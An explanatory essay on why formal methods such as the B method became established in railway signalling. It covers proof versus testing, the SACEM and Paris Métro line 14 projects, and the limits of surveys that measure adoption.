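# Why formal methods took hold in railway signalling more than in other industries

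## What are formal methods, and what does signalling software have to do?

Railway signalling is the equipment, now largely software, that keeps trains a safe distance apart and prevents two trains from being assigned the same piece of track. Formal methods are techniques for describing a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that people can prove statements about it or check them in every possible case. Computer scientists have studied these techniques since at least the 1960s (ter Beek, Chapman et al., *Formal Methods in Industry*). Many industries have tried them, but few have kept using them. Railways have a reputation as the exception. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi et al., 2026) counts them among the most fruitful areas of application, with metro software in Paris as the early showpiece.

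### Testing and proof

A small program can show what proof adds to testing. Suppose a braking train loses 1 metre per second of speed every second, so from a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/2 metres to stop. A program on board receives two whole numbers, the speed v, from 0 to 20, and the distance d in metres to a point the train must not pass, from 0 to 100. Its one line of logic applies the brakes if v × v is greater than 2 × d and otherwise outputs "carry on". The safety requirement is that the program never outputs "carry on" when the train needs more than d metres to stop.

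A tester who tries speeds of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 with distances of 0, 10, 20 and 50 metres runs twenty tests, and the program passes them all. But there are 2,121 possible pairs of inputs, so 2,101 remain untried. A proof covers every pair at once, because it doesn't depend on the particular values of v and d. The program outputs "carry on" only when v × v is at most 2 × d. Halving both sides shows that v²/2 is at most d, which is the requirement.

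Now put the program on an old processor that stores whole numbers in eight bits, so that they run up to 255 and then start again from 0. At 16 metres per second v × v should be 256, and the processor computes 0. Zero is never greater than 2 × d, so the program outputs "carry on" even when the train is already at the point it must not pass. All twenty tests still succeed. (At a speed of 20 the processor gets 144 instead of 400, which is still enough to trigger the brakes at the four distances the tester chose.)

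The proof is still correct for ordinary whole numbers, but it applies to the processor only if v × v never exceeds 255. Anyone who tries to prove that condition will fail at v = 16, where v × v is 256, and find the bug.

A proof covers every case only *within a model*. In *Models for formal methods and tools*, ter Beek (2025) warns that a result is only as good as the model behind it, and that the tools verify only the requirements someone has written down. If the rails are wet and the brakes deliver half the force the model assumes, the train will overrun even though the proof is still valid. Engineers who prove their software correct therefore still test the finished system.

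(One could object that 2,121 cases are few enough to test them all. True, but add four more inputs with a hundred values each and the count passes 200 billion.)

### What each technique delivers

"Formal methods" covers several activities, and they give their users quite different things.

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do or must never do. In the example, it is that whenever the output is "carry on", v²/2 is at most d. A specification alone doesn't prove anything about the code, but writing one is often useful. When the French firm CLEARSY checked a train control system for RATP, the public operator of the Paris Métro, moving from informal to formal reasoning often exposed gaps and unstated assumptions in the safety argument, according to ter Beek and colleagues.

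Refinement turns the specification into code in steps, each adding detail. Every step produces proof obligations, which are statements that a person or a tool must prove before the step counts as correct. In the example, "v × v is at most 255" would be an obligation of the last step, and it would stay unproved. At the end, the developers have code that provably agrees with the specification. The B method, devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial and used by the developers of Paris Métro line 14, works this way.

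Model checking needs less human effort. A tool explores all the reachable states of a model and either confirms that a property always holds or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in a violation. *Ten Diverse Formal Models for a CBTC Automatic Train Supervision System* (Mazzanti and Ferrari, 2018) gives a small example. Eight trains each have a fixed list of places to visit on a metro layout, and a train moves on when its next place is free. The trains can deadlock, blocking one another so that none can move. This can happen in two rings of track with eight places each, so the scheduling algorithm never lets more than seven trains into either ring. With this limit, the model has 1,636,535 configurations, and in all of them every train can still finish its journey. If the limit is raised to eight, deadlocks appear.

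Model checking struggles with large systems because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. To make the problem tractable, Mazzanti and Ferrari cut the full layout into three fragments. They ran one of these through ten tools. Nine finished, taking between three seconds and half an hour, and the tenth could not handle the number of states.

Static analysis examines source code without running it and looks for things that would be errors in any program, such as the overflow at 256. To avoid missing errors, the tools often consider behaviour that cannot occur, which produces false alarms. A clean result from such a tool rules out a class of error, but it doesn't show that the program does its job, since a brake controller that never brakes could also pass.

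Formal data validation checks a signalling system's data rather than its code. Suppliers usually sell one generic program plus data describing the particular site. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes this split in the Solid State Interlocking, which British Rail and two suppliers developed in the 1980s to control points and signals. Correct software is still dangerous if its track layout is wrong, so engineers write rules in logic about layouts, permitted speeds and routes, and a tool checks the whole data set against them. Ter Beek and colleagues report that when Siemens first tried such a tool on deliberately corrupted data, its engineers expected three errors and the tool found four.

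### Formal and semi-formal

In *Formal Methods in Railways*, Ferrari and ter Beek (2021) call a technique "semi-formal" rather than formal if its notation lacks an unambiguously defined syntax and semantics. Their standard example is the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of diagrams that software engineers use to document designs. Two engineers can interpret the same UML diagram differently, and then there is no single meaning to prove anything about.

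Authors differ on which methods count as formal, so their counts of users differ too. *Survey on Formal Methods and Tools in Railways* (Ferrari, ter Beek and colleagues, 2018), written for the European research project ASTRail, includes semi-formal methods under "formal methods". This choice affects counts of industrial use most. Ter Beek reports that, of 328 research papers on railways that he and Ferrari classified, 212 (65%) used strictly formal methods. Among the 79 papers with an industrial co-author, only 40 did, and the other 39 used at least some semi-formal method.

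SCADE, a graphical language from which suppliers generate control software, is near the border between formal and semi-formal methods. Boulanger's *The use of formal method for developing railway safety critical software* lists it beside B as a formal model with formal analysis. SCADE models have an exact meaning, so a team can prove properties of them, but it can also draw a model, simulate it and generate code without proving anything. The useful criterion for whether an industry relies on proof is how people used the notation. If nobody proved or exhaustively checked a property, the work was semi-formal.

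### The three layers of signalling software

The oldest layer is interlocking, which controls signals and points (the movable rails that send a train one way or another). Before a train enters a station, the interlocking locks every movable part of its route and makes sure that no part of the route is assigned to another train. The signal cannot clear until both steps are complete. After the train passes a section of the route, that section becomes available again. Engineers built mechanical interlockings from 1843, versions with electrical relays from 1929 and computer-based ones from 1978.

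Automatic train protection (ATP) stops a train from going too far or too fast once it has a route. Trackside equipment calculates how far each train may go. Onboard equipment compares the train's speed with a braking curve, which gives the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds it. The toy program above is a highly simplified ATP function.

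Automatic train supervision (ATS) decides which train goes where and when. It tracks trains and requests routes, with the aim of keeping to the timetable.

Interlocking and ATP are safety-critical. Supervision mostly isn't, because a bad request from it still has to pass through the interlocking. The deadlock in Mazzanti and Ferrari's model, for example, would have halted the service without causing a collision. *An Assessment of the Business Case for Communications-Based Train Control* (Rumsey, Colangelo and colleagues, 2013) calls supervision functions "non-vital". The term dates from when safety thinking divided everything into vital and non-vital, according to Abbott Risk Consulting's *Application Notes 9* (2022).

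Automatic train operation (ATO), the software that drives in place of a human, has a similar safeguard. It works within the limits that ATP enforces, as Athar, Kamal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems*. Faults in ATO can still create hazards, but *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Europe's Rail, 2026) treats ATP as an independent barrier against them. For speed and distance, a metro can therefore run a complicated driving program and concentrate its proof on a simpler protective one.

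On metros, these functions are often combined in one system called communications-based train control (CBTC). Trains work out their own position and exchange data by radio with computers beside the track, so a train can approach the actual position of the one ahead, whereas older systems kept a whole fixed section of track empty. Under the current standard from IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, ATP is the core of CBTC, and automatic driving and supervision are optional.

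The boundary between critical and non-critical functions is not entirely clear. Rumsey and colleagues class setting temporary speed restrictions as a non-vital supervision function. On 20 October 2017, on a Welsh line with a different kind of train control, the signalling system was not sending these restrictions to trains. Britain's accident investigators found, in RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), that one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the restriction was 30 km/h. No accident resulted. According to a summary of the investigation from Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, the data had failed to load when a computer restarted the evening before, but a screen showed it as loaded.

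### Integrity levels, and who is involved

Engineers grade how dependable a safety function must be by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level allows a tenth of the dangerous failures of the one below. *Scaling a Blockchain-based Railway Control System Prototype for Mainline Railways* (2021) gives tolerable rates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for SIL 1 and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3. By the same progression, SIL 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in about 11,000 years of continuous running.

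Interlocking and train protection are usually rated SIL 4. Simple train stops, which act only at certain points on the line and back up a human driver, are one exception. *Intermittent and Continous ATP*, from IRSE, the professional body of signal engineers, notes that the literature puts such systems at SIL 2.

Rates like these make sense for parts that wear out, but software failures don't come from wear. The eight-bit program fails every time at 16 metres per second. It is also impossible to run a test for 11,000 years. For software, the level therefore sets how strict the development and checking must be, which makes proof attractive as evidence.

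Several parties have a say in how much evidence of safety is enough. The operator, such as RATP or New York City Transit, buys the system and runs trains with it. The supplier, such as Siemens or Alstom, develops the product and sells versions of it to many operators. Suppliers sometimes get help from a specialist like CLEARSY, whose Atelier B is the main industrial tool for the B method. An assessor independent of the developers judges whether the evidence is sufficient. In Europe the standards body is CENELEC, which issued the software standard EN 50128 in 2001 and has since replaced it with EN 50716. Both standards recommend formal methods for the most critical software. There is usually a government regulator too. ORR's *Command, controlling and signalling* describes the British regulator's formal role in authorising equipment into service.

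### The puzzle

Aircraft and cars also run software that can kill people, and their makers could have bought the same tools. Yet ter Beek and colleagues note that recent industrial use of the original B method has declined outside the railway sector, while the method still has large customers within it. Something about railways, or about the people who buy and build for them, explains the difference. Other industries, including AI development, can't copy it if itLies in the trains themselves, but perhaps can if it lies in the customers, the contracts or the rules.

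There are five main candidates:

- Signalling may be an unusually closed problem, in which a short list of rules about trains, points and track captures most of what safety requires.
- Signal engineers had a fail-safe tradition long before computers, and because most failures have an obvious safe state, stopped trains, it is easier to state what the software must guarantee.
- Operators, RATP above all, may have demanded proof and had the buying power to get it.
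- A small number of suppliers sell the same products for decades, so they can spread the cost of a proof over many lines.
- Standards recommend formal methods for the most critical software, and assessors may have come to expect them.

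## How was the software of Paris Métro line 14 proved?

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. The supplier, Matra Transport International (now part of Siemens), had developed all the safety-critical software with the B method and proved that the code agreed with its specification. The practice began about ten years earlier on another Paris line, where engineers set out to prove a program they had already written. This was laborious, and on line 14 Matra instead started with the specification and developed the code from it.

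### SACEM: proof after the fact

SACEM is an automatic train protection system for line A of the RER, the regional express network around Paris. RATP wanted to run a train every two minutes instead of every two and a half, which would save it from building another line. No French railway had given software a safety-critical role before. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed RATP and the lead developer, GEC Alsthom (now Alstom), for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom told them that safety seemed to call for exhaustive testing, which was impossible. Around 1980 he started reading the research literature and found a technique devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare.

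Hoare's technique attaches two statements to each procedure (a named piece of a program). The precondition is what is assumed to be true when the procedure starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it ends. For the toy braking program, the precondition is the permitted range of v and d, and the postcondition is the safety requirement. A proof goes through the code line by line to show that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end. SACEM's engineers wrote these statements by hand for procedures in the programming language Modula-2.

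Someone who writes the assertions by reading the code can describe a bug instead of catching it. On the eight-bit processor, the toy program outputs "carry on" only if the remainder of v² after division by 256 is at most 2 × d. This postcondition is true and easy to prove, but the program still lets a train travelling at 16 metres per second run past the point it must not pass.

According to *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994), the certification authorities therefore asked for a separate check of the postconditions. A ten-person team rewrote the specification in B, starting from the top and adding detail. Engineers also worked upwards from the assertions on the code to more general ones. Where the two efforts met, the team compared them by hand because B had no tools yet. Craigen and colleagues report that the team found 15 to 20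 differences.

Some of the errors were dangerous. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recalls that on-site tests exposed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended, and that proof then let engineers fix safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin's slides for the same talk count about 20 unsafe scenarios, all corrected before the system entered service in 1989. These are probably the same findings as the 15 to 20 differences. (The slides name Z, an earlier notation of Abrial's, where the developers name B.)

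The effort was enormous. SACEM took 315,000 person-hours, and verification and validation cost one and a half times as much as design. If that ratio holds for the whole project, they took about 190,000 hours, or somewhat over 100 person-years. Formal work accounted for 120,000 hours, and it covered 9,000 lines of safety-critical code, so each line took more than 13 hours. (Another 6,000 lines were not critical. Bonvoisin's slides give a total of over 60,000 lines, which is hard to square with the developers' own figure.)

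The proof didn't reduce the amount of testing. It covered only the main functions and not the most general requirements. B also couldn't express timing, so the engineers checked timing by simulation.

GEC Alsthom concluded that it would be more efficient to use B *during* development. It did so for a Calcutta metro speed control system of about 3,000 lines of code, and for a French main-line system of about 19,000 lines. On the main-line system, the team gave up part of the proof to meet its deadlines. Line 14's software was several times larger than the main-line system.

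### From requirements to a B model

Line 14's control system divides the track into sections, each with its own computer, and every automatic train carries another. The section computer works out where the trains are and tells each automatic train which point on the track it must not pass. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), who worked on RATP's own checks of the system, describe the development process in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Météor was the project's name for line 14). The process started with written functional specifications, from which Matra's engineers derived software requirements for each type of computer. They then expressed those requirements as a model in B.

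A B model consists of modules called abstract machines. Each has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a statement about the variables that must be true at all times. Dehbonei and Mejia give an example of a safety invariant: if the current speed exceeds the allowed speed, the emergency brake is on. A toy machine with that invariant could look like this:

```
MACHINE Speed_Check
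VARIABLES speed, limit, brake
INVARIANT
  speed : 0..100 & limit : 0..100 & brake : BOOL &
  (speed > limit => brake = TRUE)
INITIALISATION
  speed := 0 || limit := 0 || brake := TRUE
OPERATIONS
  new_speed(s) =
    PRE s : 0..100
    THEN speed := s
    END
END
```

The colon means "belongs to", `=>` means "implies", and `||` joins changes that happen at the same time. The operation `new_speed` runs whenever a new measurement `s` arrives, and it only stores the value.

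For this operation a tool generates a proof obligation: if the invariant is true beforehand and s is in range, the invariant must still be true afterwards. To get the statement to prove, the tool replaces `speed` with s in the invariant. The interesting part is then:

*Given that speed > limit implies brake = TRUE, prove that s > limit implies brake = TRUE.*

Nobody can prove this, because it's false. Suppose the train is doing 50 km/h under a limit of 60 with the brake off, and the next measurement is 70. The operation stores 70 and leaves the brake off. The remedy is to change the body of the operation to

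```
speed := s || IF s > limit THEN brake := TRUE END
```

and now the proof has two easy cases. If s is greater than the limit, the operation has just set the brake to TRUE. If it isn't, the invariant demands nothing.

So far a careful programmer would have got this right without B. But suppose the machine has a second operation, which receives a new speed limit. If the limit drops from 60 to 40 while the train is doing 50, the brake must come on even though the train hasn't sped up. Programmers and testers are more likely to forget this case. The tool generates an obligation for *every* operation, so if the second one fails to apply the brake, nobody will be able to prove its obligation.

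### From the model to Ada

The first model describes what the software must achieve and can leave out how. For example, it may use mathematical sets, which the programming languages ordinarily used for this kind of work don't provide. Refinement replaces these sets step by step with things a computer can handle.

Line 14's software had to record which "virtual blocks" (subdivisions of the track) might contain a train. In a toy version, the abstract model has a set called `occupied`, and when a train enters block b, an operation adds b to the set. The refined model instead has an array with one TRUE or FALSE entry per block, and the operation sets entry b to TRUE. An extra invariant links the two models: entry b is TRUE exactly when b belongs to `occupied`. The new proof obligation is to show that this link still holds after both versions of the operation have run. The proof fails if the refined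 operation sets the wrong entry, such as b + 1.

The last refinement is written in B0, a restricted part of the B language. According to *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024), B0 has no sets or quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). Dehbonei and Mejia's translation rules also excluded pointers, floating-point numbers and memory allocation while the program runs. With these restrictions, the last refinement is so close to an ordinary program that it can be translated mechanically.

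The B proofs did not cover the translator, and a bug there could introduce errors into correct B0 code. Matra therefore had the code translated into Ada twice, by separate translators, so that a fault in one would show up as a difference between the results. A specially coded processor guarded against hardware faults.

### Proving 27,800 statements

The finished models had about 115,000 lines of B in 1,150 components, and the translators produced 86,000 lines of Ada from them. (Boulanger and Gallardo give 150,000 lines of Ada, but their count includes the data that describe the metro line.) The models generated 27,800 proof obligations, and Matra's team proved them all.

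As delivered, the automatic prover in Atelier B proved 81% of the obligations, and after the team customised it, it proved 92%. People proved the remaining 2,254 interactively, by guiding the prover step by step. A statement that the prover fails to prove may be false or merely too difficult for it, so somebody has to check. Engineers new to B got two weeks of training.

Customising the prover mostly means adding rules of inference, and a false rule can let it "prove" a program that doesn't work. For example, the rule "if a × c is at most b × c, then a is at most b" works for every positive c, but when c is 0 it lets the prover conclude that 5 is at most 3. So the added rules need proofs of their own. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that engineers added 3,000 rules for a later automatic pilot with 23,000 obligations. A tool proved 85% of the rules, which left about 450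 for people to prove by hand.

A mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, puts the interactive proof on line 14 at 7.1 person-months. That works out to roughly 320 obligations per person per month, or about 15 per working day. The total is surprisingly small beside SACEM's 120,000 hours of formal work, but the two aren't directly comparable because the line 14 figure excludes writing the models.

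The same post gives 4.6 person-months for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, which Siemens, Matra's successor, finished in 2006. Ter Beek and colleagues report 43,610 obligations for that project, of which people proved 3.3% by hand. That is roughly 310 per person-month, almost the same pace as on line 14, but far fewer obligations had to be proved by hand.

One reason is that the tools had improved. Over successive releases of Atelier B, the share of proof obligations that its prover could handle alone rose from 35% to 80%. Another reason is that software had taken over part of the modelling. In the Roissy project, an automatic refinement tool generated 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B, according to Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021). Even at its lowest setting, the prover handled 89% of the obligations.

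Proof nevertheless remained a substantial part of the development cost, according to *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017). Atelier B's own two provers date from the 1990s, and the project described in that paper connected newer ones to it. *BARReL* (2026) does something similar with Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians.

### What the proof replaced

Engineers ordinarily test each unit of code, then test the units in combination, and finally test whether the whole does what the customer asked for. Matra did no unit testing on the proved software. Proof also made most of the integration testing unnecessary, because engineers had to prove that each module called the others correctly. Accounts differ on how much integration testing remained. Boulanger and Gallardo describe all the test phases as reduced to functional tests, while ter Beek and colleagues say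 that integration tests continued. The accounts agree that Matra still tested the software as a whole.

*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in the functional, integration and on-site tests or in service since October 1998. The paper comes from CLEARSY, the maker of Atelier B.

RATP checked the software itself rather than relying on the proof from its supplier, Matra. Its team built 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulated line. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work led to 400 criticisms of the specifications on safety grounds and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. Matra corrected every safety-critical anomaly before the final release.

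Both accounts can be true, because RATP's team counted anomalies throughout development, while CLEARSY's claim covers only the period after the proof was complete. The 400 criticisms also concern documents whose correctness the B proof assumed. The strength of "no bug found" as evidence also depends on who looked for bugs and how hard they looked.

### What stayed informal

The main informal step was the first, translating written requirements into B. In the process that Dehbonei and Mejia describe at GEC Alsthom, a safety team works out which states of the system could be dangerous and writes constraints in ordinary language, which the design team then restates as invariants. If the safety team overlooks a danger, there will be no invariant for it and so no proof obligation. People can only check this step by reading, arguing and testing, which is why the functional tests were kept.

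GEC Alsthom also used B only for the application software, which runs its steps one at a time in a fixed order. A small real-time monitor beneath it collected data from the hardware and started the application at regular intervals. Engineers developed the monitor with standard techniques.

Line 14 also kept its data apart from its generic code. Matra's proofs assumed that these data had certain properties, such as consistency in the layout, so the data needed separate checks. RATP used one tool to reconstruct the description of the line from the data prepared for each computer and compare it with the original. A second tool checked the data against formal safety rules. Boulanger and Gallardo say that the reconstruction alone exposed "a great many errors".

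### How long the software lasted

Line 14 was extended at its northern end in 2003 and its southern end in 2007, yet Bonvoisin said in 2016 that the software had never needed modification in its 18 years of service. Keeping the code separate from the data presumably helped, because a new station mostly changes the data. Bonvoisin's statement predates the extension to Mairie de Saint-Ouen, which RATP's *Ligne 14 Heritage* dates to the end of 2020.

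By then RATP had ordered a replacement, giving Siemens a contract in 2018 to renew the automation and extend it along a line that would double in length. The new system, a CBTC product called Trainguard MT, carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*, so the original had been in service for a little over 25 years. Siemens Mobility (2024) gives capacity, reliability and efficiency as the reasons for the change. Trains can now run 85 seconds apart.

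The replacement is probably derived from the system it replaced. Leuschel writes that Siemens developed a product in B for line 14 and then adapted it for many other metros, including Paris line 4. Siemens Mobility (2025) says that lines 1, 4 and 14 now run the same driverless system.

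## How widely are formal methods used in railway signalling?

Nobody has measured what share of the world's signalling software comes with a proof. Researchers have surveyed the field several times, but they mostly questioned people who already worked with formal methods, so the answers tell us more about what users do than how many there are. Named projects and products show that proof spread well beyond line 14, but most signalling organisations probably still work without it. In *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems* (2025), ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi, who have all chaired a European working group on the subject, call railways by far the richest source of success stories. They add that formal methods "as yet do not pervade" critical software, even in railways.

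### The ASTRail questionnaire

In 2017 the ASTRail researchers gave a five-minute questionnaire to participants at RSSRail, a conference for academics and practitioners interested in applying formal methods to railways. *On the Industrial Uptake of Formal Methods in the Railway Domain* (Basile, ter Beek and colleagues, 2018) reports that of the 44 people who answered, 22 were academics, 21 worked for railway companies and one came from aerospace and defence. Of the respondents, 52% had more than ten years of experience with formal methods.

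Basile and colleagues asked respondents how many industrial railway projects they or their teams had used formal or semi-formal methods in, and 93% reported at least one. The researchers treated the other three people (7%) as outliers and dropped their later answers. That makes sense in a study of how people apply the methods, but it removes the only non-users in the sample.

Of the remaining 41 people, 25 (61%) had applied the methods to interlockings. It would be easy to misread this as 61% of interlockings, or 61% of signal engineers, and it is neither. Some of the 25 may even have had the same project in mind, since people could answer for their teams. Seventeen had applied the methods to train protection or control. Sixteen had applied them to CBTC, and 16 to ERTMS/ETCS, the European standard for train control on main lines. (Respondents could tick several systems.)

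Tools for the B method were used far more than any others, by both academics and industrial users. About 40 other tools had a few users each. Apart from B, the two groups had only four entries in common: the Matlab suite (which includes the modelling tool Simulink), SCADE, Petri nets and Monte Carlo simulation. Monte Carlo simulation is an odd entry because it runs a model many times with random inputs rather than covering every case.

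Academics also named many model checkers that the industrial respondents didn't. Basile and colleagues suggest that in joint projects the academic partner often does the advanced verification. If so, universities did that work in some of the survey's "industrial projects".

The survey comes with a margin of error. Assuming that 1,000 people apply formal methods in railways, Basile and colleagues put it at 10.5 percentage points, with 85% confidence. The standard formula for a random sample of n people from a population of N is

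margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

where p is the proportion in question and z depends on the confidence level (1.44 for 85%). With n = 44, N = 1,000 and p = 0.5, which gives the widest margin, the result is 1.44 × 0.0754 × 0.978, or 10.6 points. So the arithmetic is about right, though at the more customary 95% confidence the margin would be 14.5 points. The guess of 1,000 barely matters. With a population of a million, the margin at 85% confidence would only rise to 10.9 points.

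The formula does require a random sample, in which everyone in the population has the same chance of being included. These 44 people chose to attend one conference and then chose to answer. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 go to such conferences and 60% of those work on interlockings, while only 30% of the other 900 do. The true figure is then 33%, but a sample from the conference would give a figure near 60%, far outside the margin. The survey could also miss some uses because, as Basile and colleagues point out, important applications may be confidential and the people behind them may not attend.

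Even a perfect random sample wouldn't help measure adoption, because the assumed population includes only people who apply formal methods.

### The X2Rail-2 questionnaires

X2Rail-2 and ASTRail were both part of Shift2Rail, a European Union railway research programme. X2Rail-2 sent out two questionnaires of its own, one small and one large. *Adopting Formal Methods in an Industrial Setting*, by ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues, combines their results with ASTRail's.

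The small questionnaire went to 22 people, of whom 17 answered. A third worked for suppliers, a third for research institutions and a quarter for infrastructure managers, the organisations responsible for the track and signals. On average they had ten years of experience in signalling and nine in formal methods. Most had worked on projects that used formal methods and delivered either a pilot or a system in revenue service. This is good evidence that working railways use the methods, most often in interlockings and next in onboard software. It doesn't show how common that use is, because such a small group of specialists can't be expected to be typical of the industry.

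The large questionnaire is more interesting because it reached a wider group of people who work in signalling. X2Rail-2 invited 500 people, and the 86 who answered had an average of 20 years of signalling experience. Of these, 38% worked for infrastructure managers, 28% for engineering firms and 16% for suppliers, while research and safety assessment accounted for 5% each. More than half had used formal methods "directly or indirectly".

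More than half of the 86 respondents, or at least 44 people, had used formal methods, but the other 414 people invited didn't answer. If none of those 414 had ever used formal methods, the share among everyone invited would be about 9%. If all of them had, it would be at least 92%. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey alone can't rule out either. If the people who didn't answer were half as likely to be users as those who did, the share would be about 30%. I would guess the true share is below half, since people with no experience of a subject are less likely to answer questions about it.

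Indirect use is also a broad category. About 14 of the 86 respondents worked for suppliers, the companies that write most of the software. Even if all 14 were users, at least 30 of the 44 or more users worked elsewhere. An infrastructure manager's employee could presumably count as an indirect user if a supplier had proved something about a system the employee helped to buy.

### Does Simulink count?

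Neither project defined "formal method" for its respondents, so they decided for themselves what counted. Many named SCADE and Simulink, which engineers can use with or without proving anything. After merging the answers, ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues ranked B first, followed by tools such as these two. They kept SCADE and Simulink on the list of formal tools because respondents had cited them as offering formal verification. They also kept Rhapsody, which offers simulation and test generation but no formal verification. They describe industry's idea of a formal method as "rather liberal" and concede that the lack of a definition makes the results less valuable.

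A stricter count would include only proof and exhaustive checking. In the ASTRail survey, 74% of the people who had used formal methods reported using them for formal verification. The rest had used them only for other tasks, such as writing specifications, simulation or generating code. Excluding this group lowers the share of the conference sample with industrial experience from 93% to about 70%. In the small X2Rail-2 questionnaire, half the respondents had used formal methods to verify designs and a quarter to verify code.

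The stricter count wouldn't displace B, which exists for the sake of proof, but it would include a narrower range of other companies and projects. It would leave out, for example, the train protection system of the Rio de Janeiro metro, which Basile and colleagues cited in 2018, alongside line 14, as a notable application of formal methods. Engineers at General Electric's signalling business modelled the onboard software in Simulink and Stateflow, its companion tool for state machines. According to Basile, ter Beek and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Railway Systems*, the engineers then tested the model's behaviour and used abstract interpretation, a kind of static analysis, to rule out run-time errors such as overflows, while formal verification was "a side activity".

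The exhaustive checking in Rio covered only things that would be errors in any program. Tests provided most of the confidence that the brakes come on when they should. A count of formal methods projects could reasonably include Rio or leave it out, and experts disagree about whether the tools are formal. *Research Directions Regarding the Adoption of Formal Methods in the Railway Signaling*, by Rizopoulos, Olsson and colleagues, calls Stateflow semi-formal.

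### Counting papers and professionals

Ferrari and ter Beek's mapping study, the source of the 328 papers mentioned earlier, does not depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Ter Beek (2025) describes the procedure in *Formal Methods and Tools in Railways*. A search of four publishers' databases, with some later additions, gave 4,346 results. Screening by title and abstract reduced these to 724, and applying quality and relevance criteria reduced them to 328. The papers run up to 2020, and 143 of them (44%) date from the last five years covered.

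Industry took part in 24% of the papers, but only about half of those, or 12% of the total, used strictly formal methods. Only 1.5%, about five papers, were full case studies. Ter Beek adds that researchers typically work on high-level models and pay little attention to source code.

This is a census of research, and research can flourish without much deployment. The most advanced level of ETCS dispenses with trackside train detection and relies on trains to report their own positions. It has attracted a large formal methods literature, including many studies of one simplified version. Yet in their 2025 review ter Beek and colleagues write that safety concerns had so far kept railways from deploying it. Deployment can also go on without research papers, because a supplier that has used B for twenty years has little reason to publish an article about each new metro line. (Projects that do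 get written up may be unrepresentative in other ways, too.)

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed professionals in all industries. Between August 2017 and March 2019, they advertised a questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and newsletters, some devoted to formal methods or safety, and personally invited more than 30 people. They estimated that they reached up to 20,000 people, of whom 216 answered, a response rate between 1% and 2%. Half of the 216 had used formal methods in practice, as engineers or consultants, and 72% had used them in an academic setting.

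Half of the respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, who were volunteers from every industry, used formal methods. The share among all professionals in critical software is obviously lower, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler don't claim otherwise. They suspect that so few respondents lacked experience because the survey reached them through specialist channels. The large X2Rail-2 questionnaire needs similar caution, since its figure for railway respondents was not much higher, at "more than half". The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but showing that railways are ahead of other industries would take better evidence than this.

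### Where the systems run

No newer survey seems to have replaced these. In a talk in London in March 2025, ter Beek still relied on the mapping study and on tool rankings from the older questionnaires. Later that year, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues published *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), which reports interviews with seven users of a single tool at companies such as ASML and Philips. They describe railway infrastructure as one of the niches to which formal methods were long confined, but they collected no railway data.

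The remaining evidence is lists of projects. These lists don't give the total number of projects, so they can't show what share used formal methods. Experts also choose which projects to include. Ter Beek and colleagues say they selected the cases in *Formal Methods in Industry* using their own expertise. Still, a list can show where formal methods have been used and for what kinds of system.

The 2025 review by ter Beek and colleagues lists the Paris projects, the Roissy shuttle and the Calcutta metro, along with Paris line 1 and the Canarsie line in New York, whose systems derive from line 14's. It also lists Alstom's U400, a train control product that operates on about 100 metro lines worldwide, the largest deployment figure in the literature cited here. Engineers analysed U400 with B on an industrial scale, but the analysis concerned the zone controller, the trackside computer that works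 out how far each train may go. The figure of 100 lines therefore doesn't mean that each line has a complete proof of its software, though an error found in a shared component could affect all of them.

Vendors give a similar account with fewer reservations. CLEARSY's *Formal methods and formal data validation for railways* states that the major suppliers use formal methods for CBTC, and that New York's transit operator asks its suppliers for a formal demonstration that trains can't collide. It also names Siemens Mobility, RATP and Alstom as users of formal data validation. CLEARSY sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in making the practice look normal. But naming customers is riskier than making a general claim of wide use, and other sources also report RATP's and Siemens's data checks. CLEARSY concedes in *An overview of formal methods for safer systems* (2026) that industrial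 adoption remains limited to systems that cannot tolerate faults.

Lines on at least three continents use software developed with B, but most of the B work traces back to a small group of French organisations: RATP, Matra and its successor Siemens, Alstom, and CLEARSY. Calcutta bought its B-developed speed control system from GEC Alsthom, and New York's system descends from one built for Paris. Neither case shows that local engineers took up formal methods.

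In Italy, universities and a national research institute have long worked alongside suppliers. In an early collaboration, researchers used a model checker to verify safety properties of an interlocking from Ansaldo Trasporti. General Electric's signalling engineers, whose business later became part of Alstom, preferred Simulink and Stateflow, as in Rio. Two of the people who wrote up the X2Rail-2 results worked for Trafikverket, Sweden's national infrastructure manager. For China, the 2025 review cites a formal model of one scenario in the national train control standard, which is research rather than deployment. All the railway questionnaires came from European projects, so they are a poor guide to practice in China, India or Japan.

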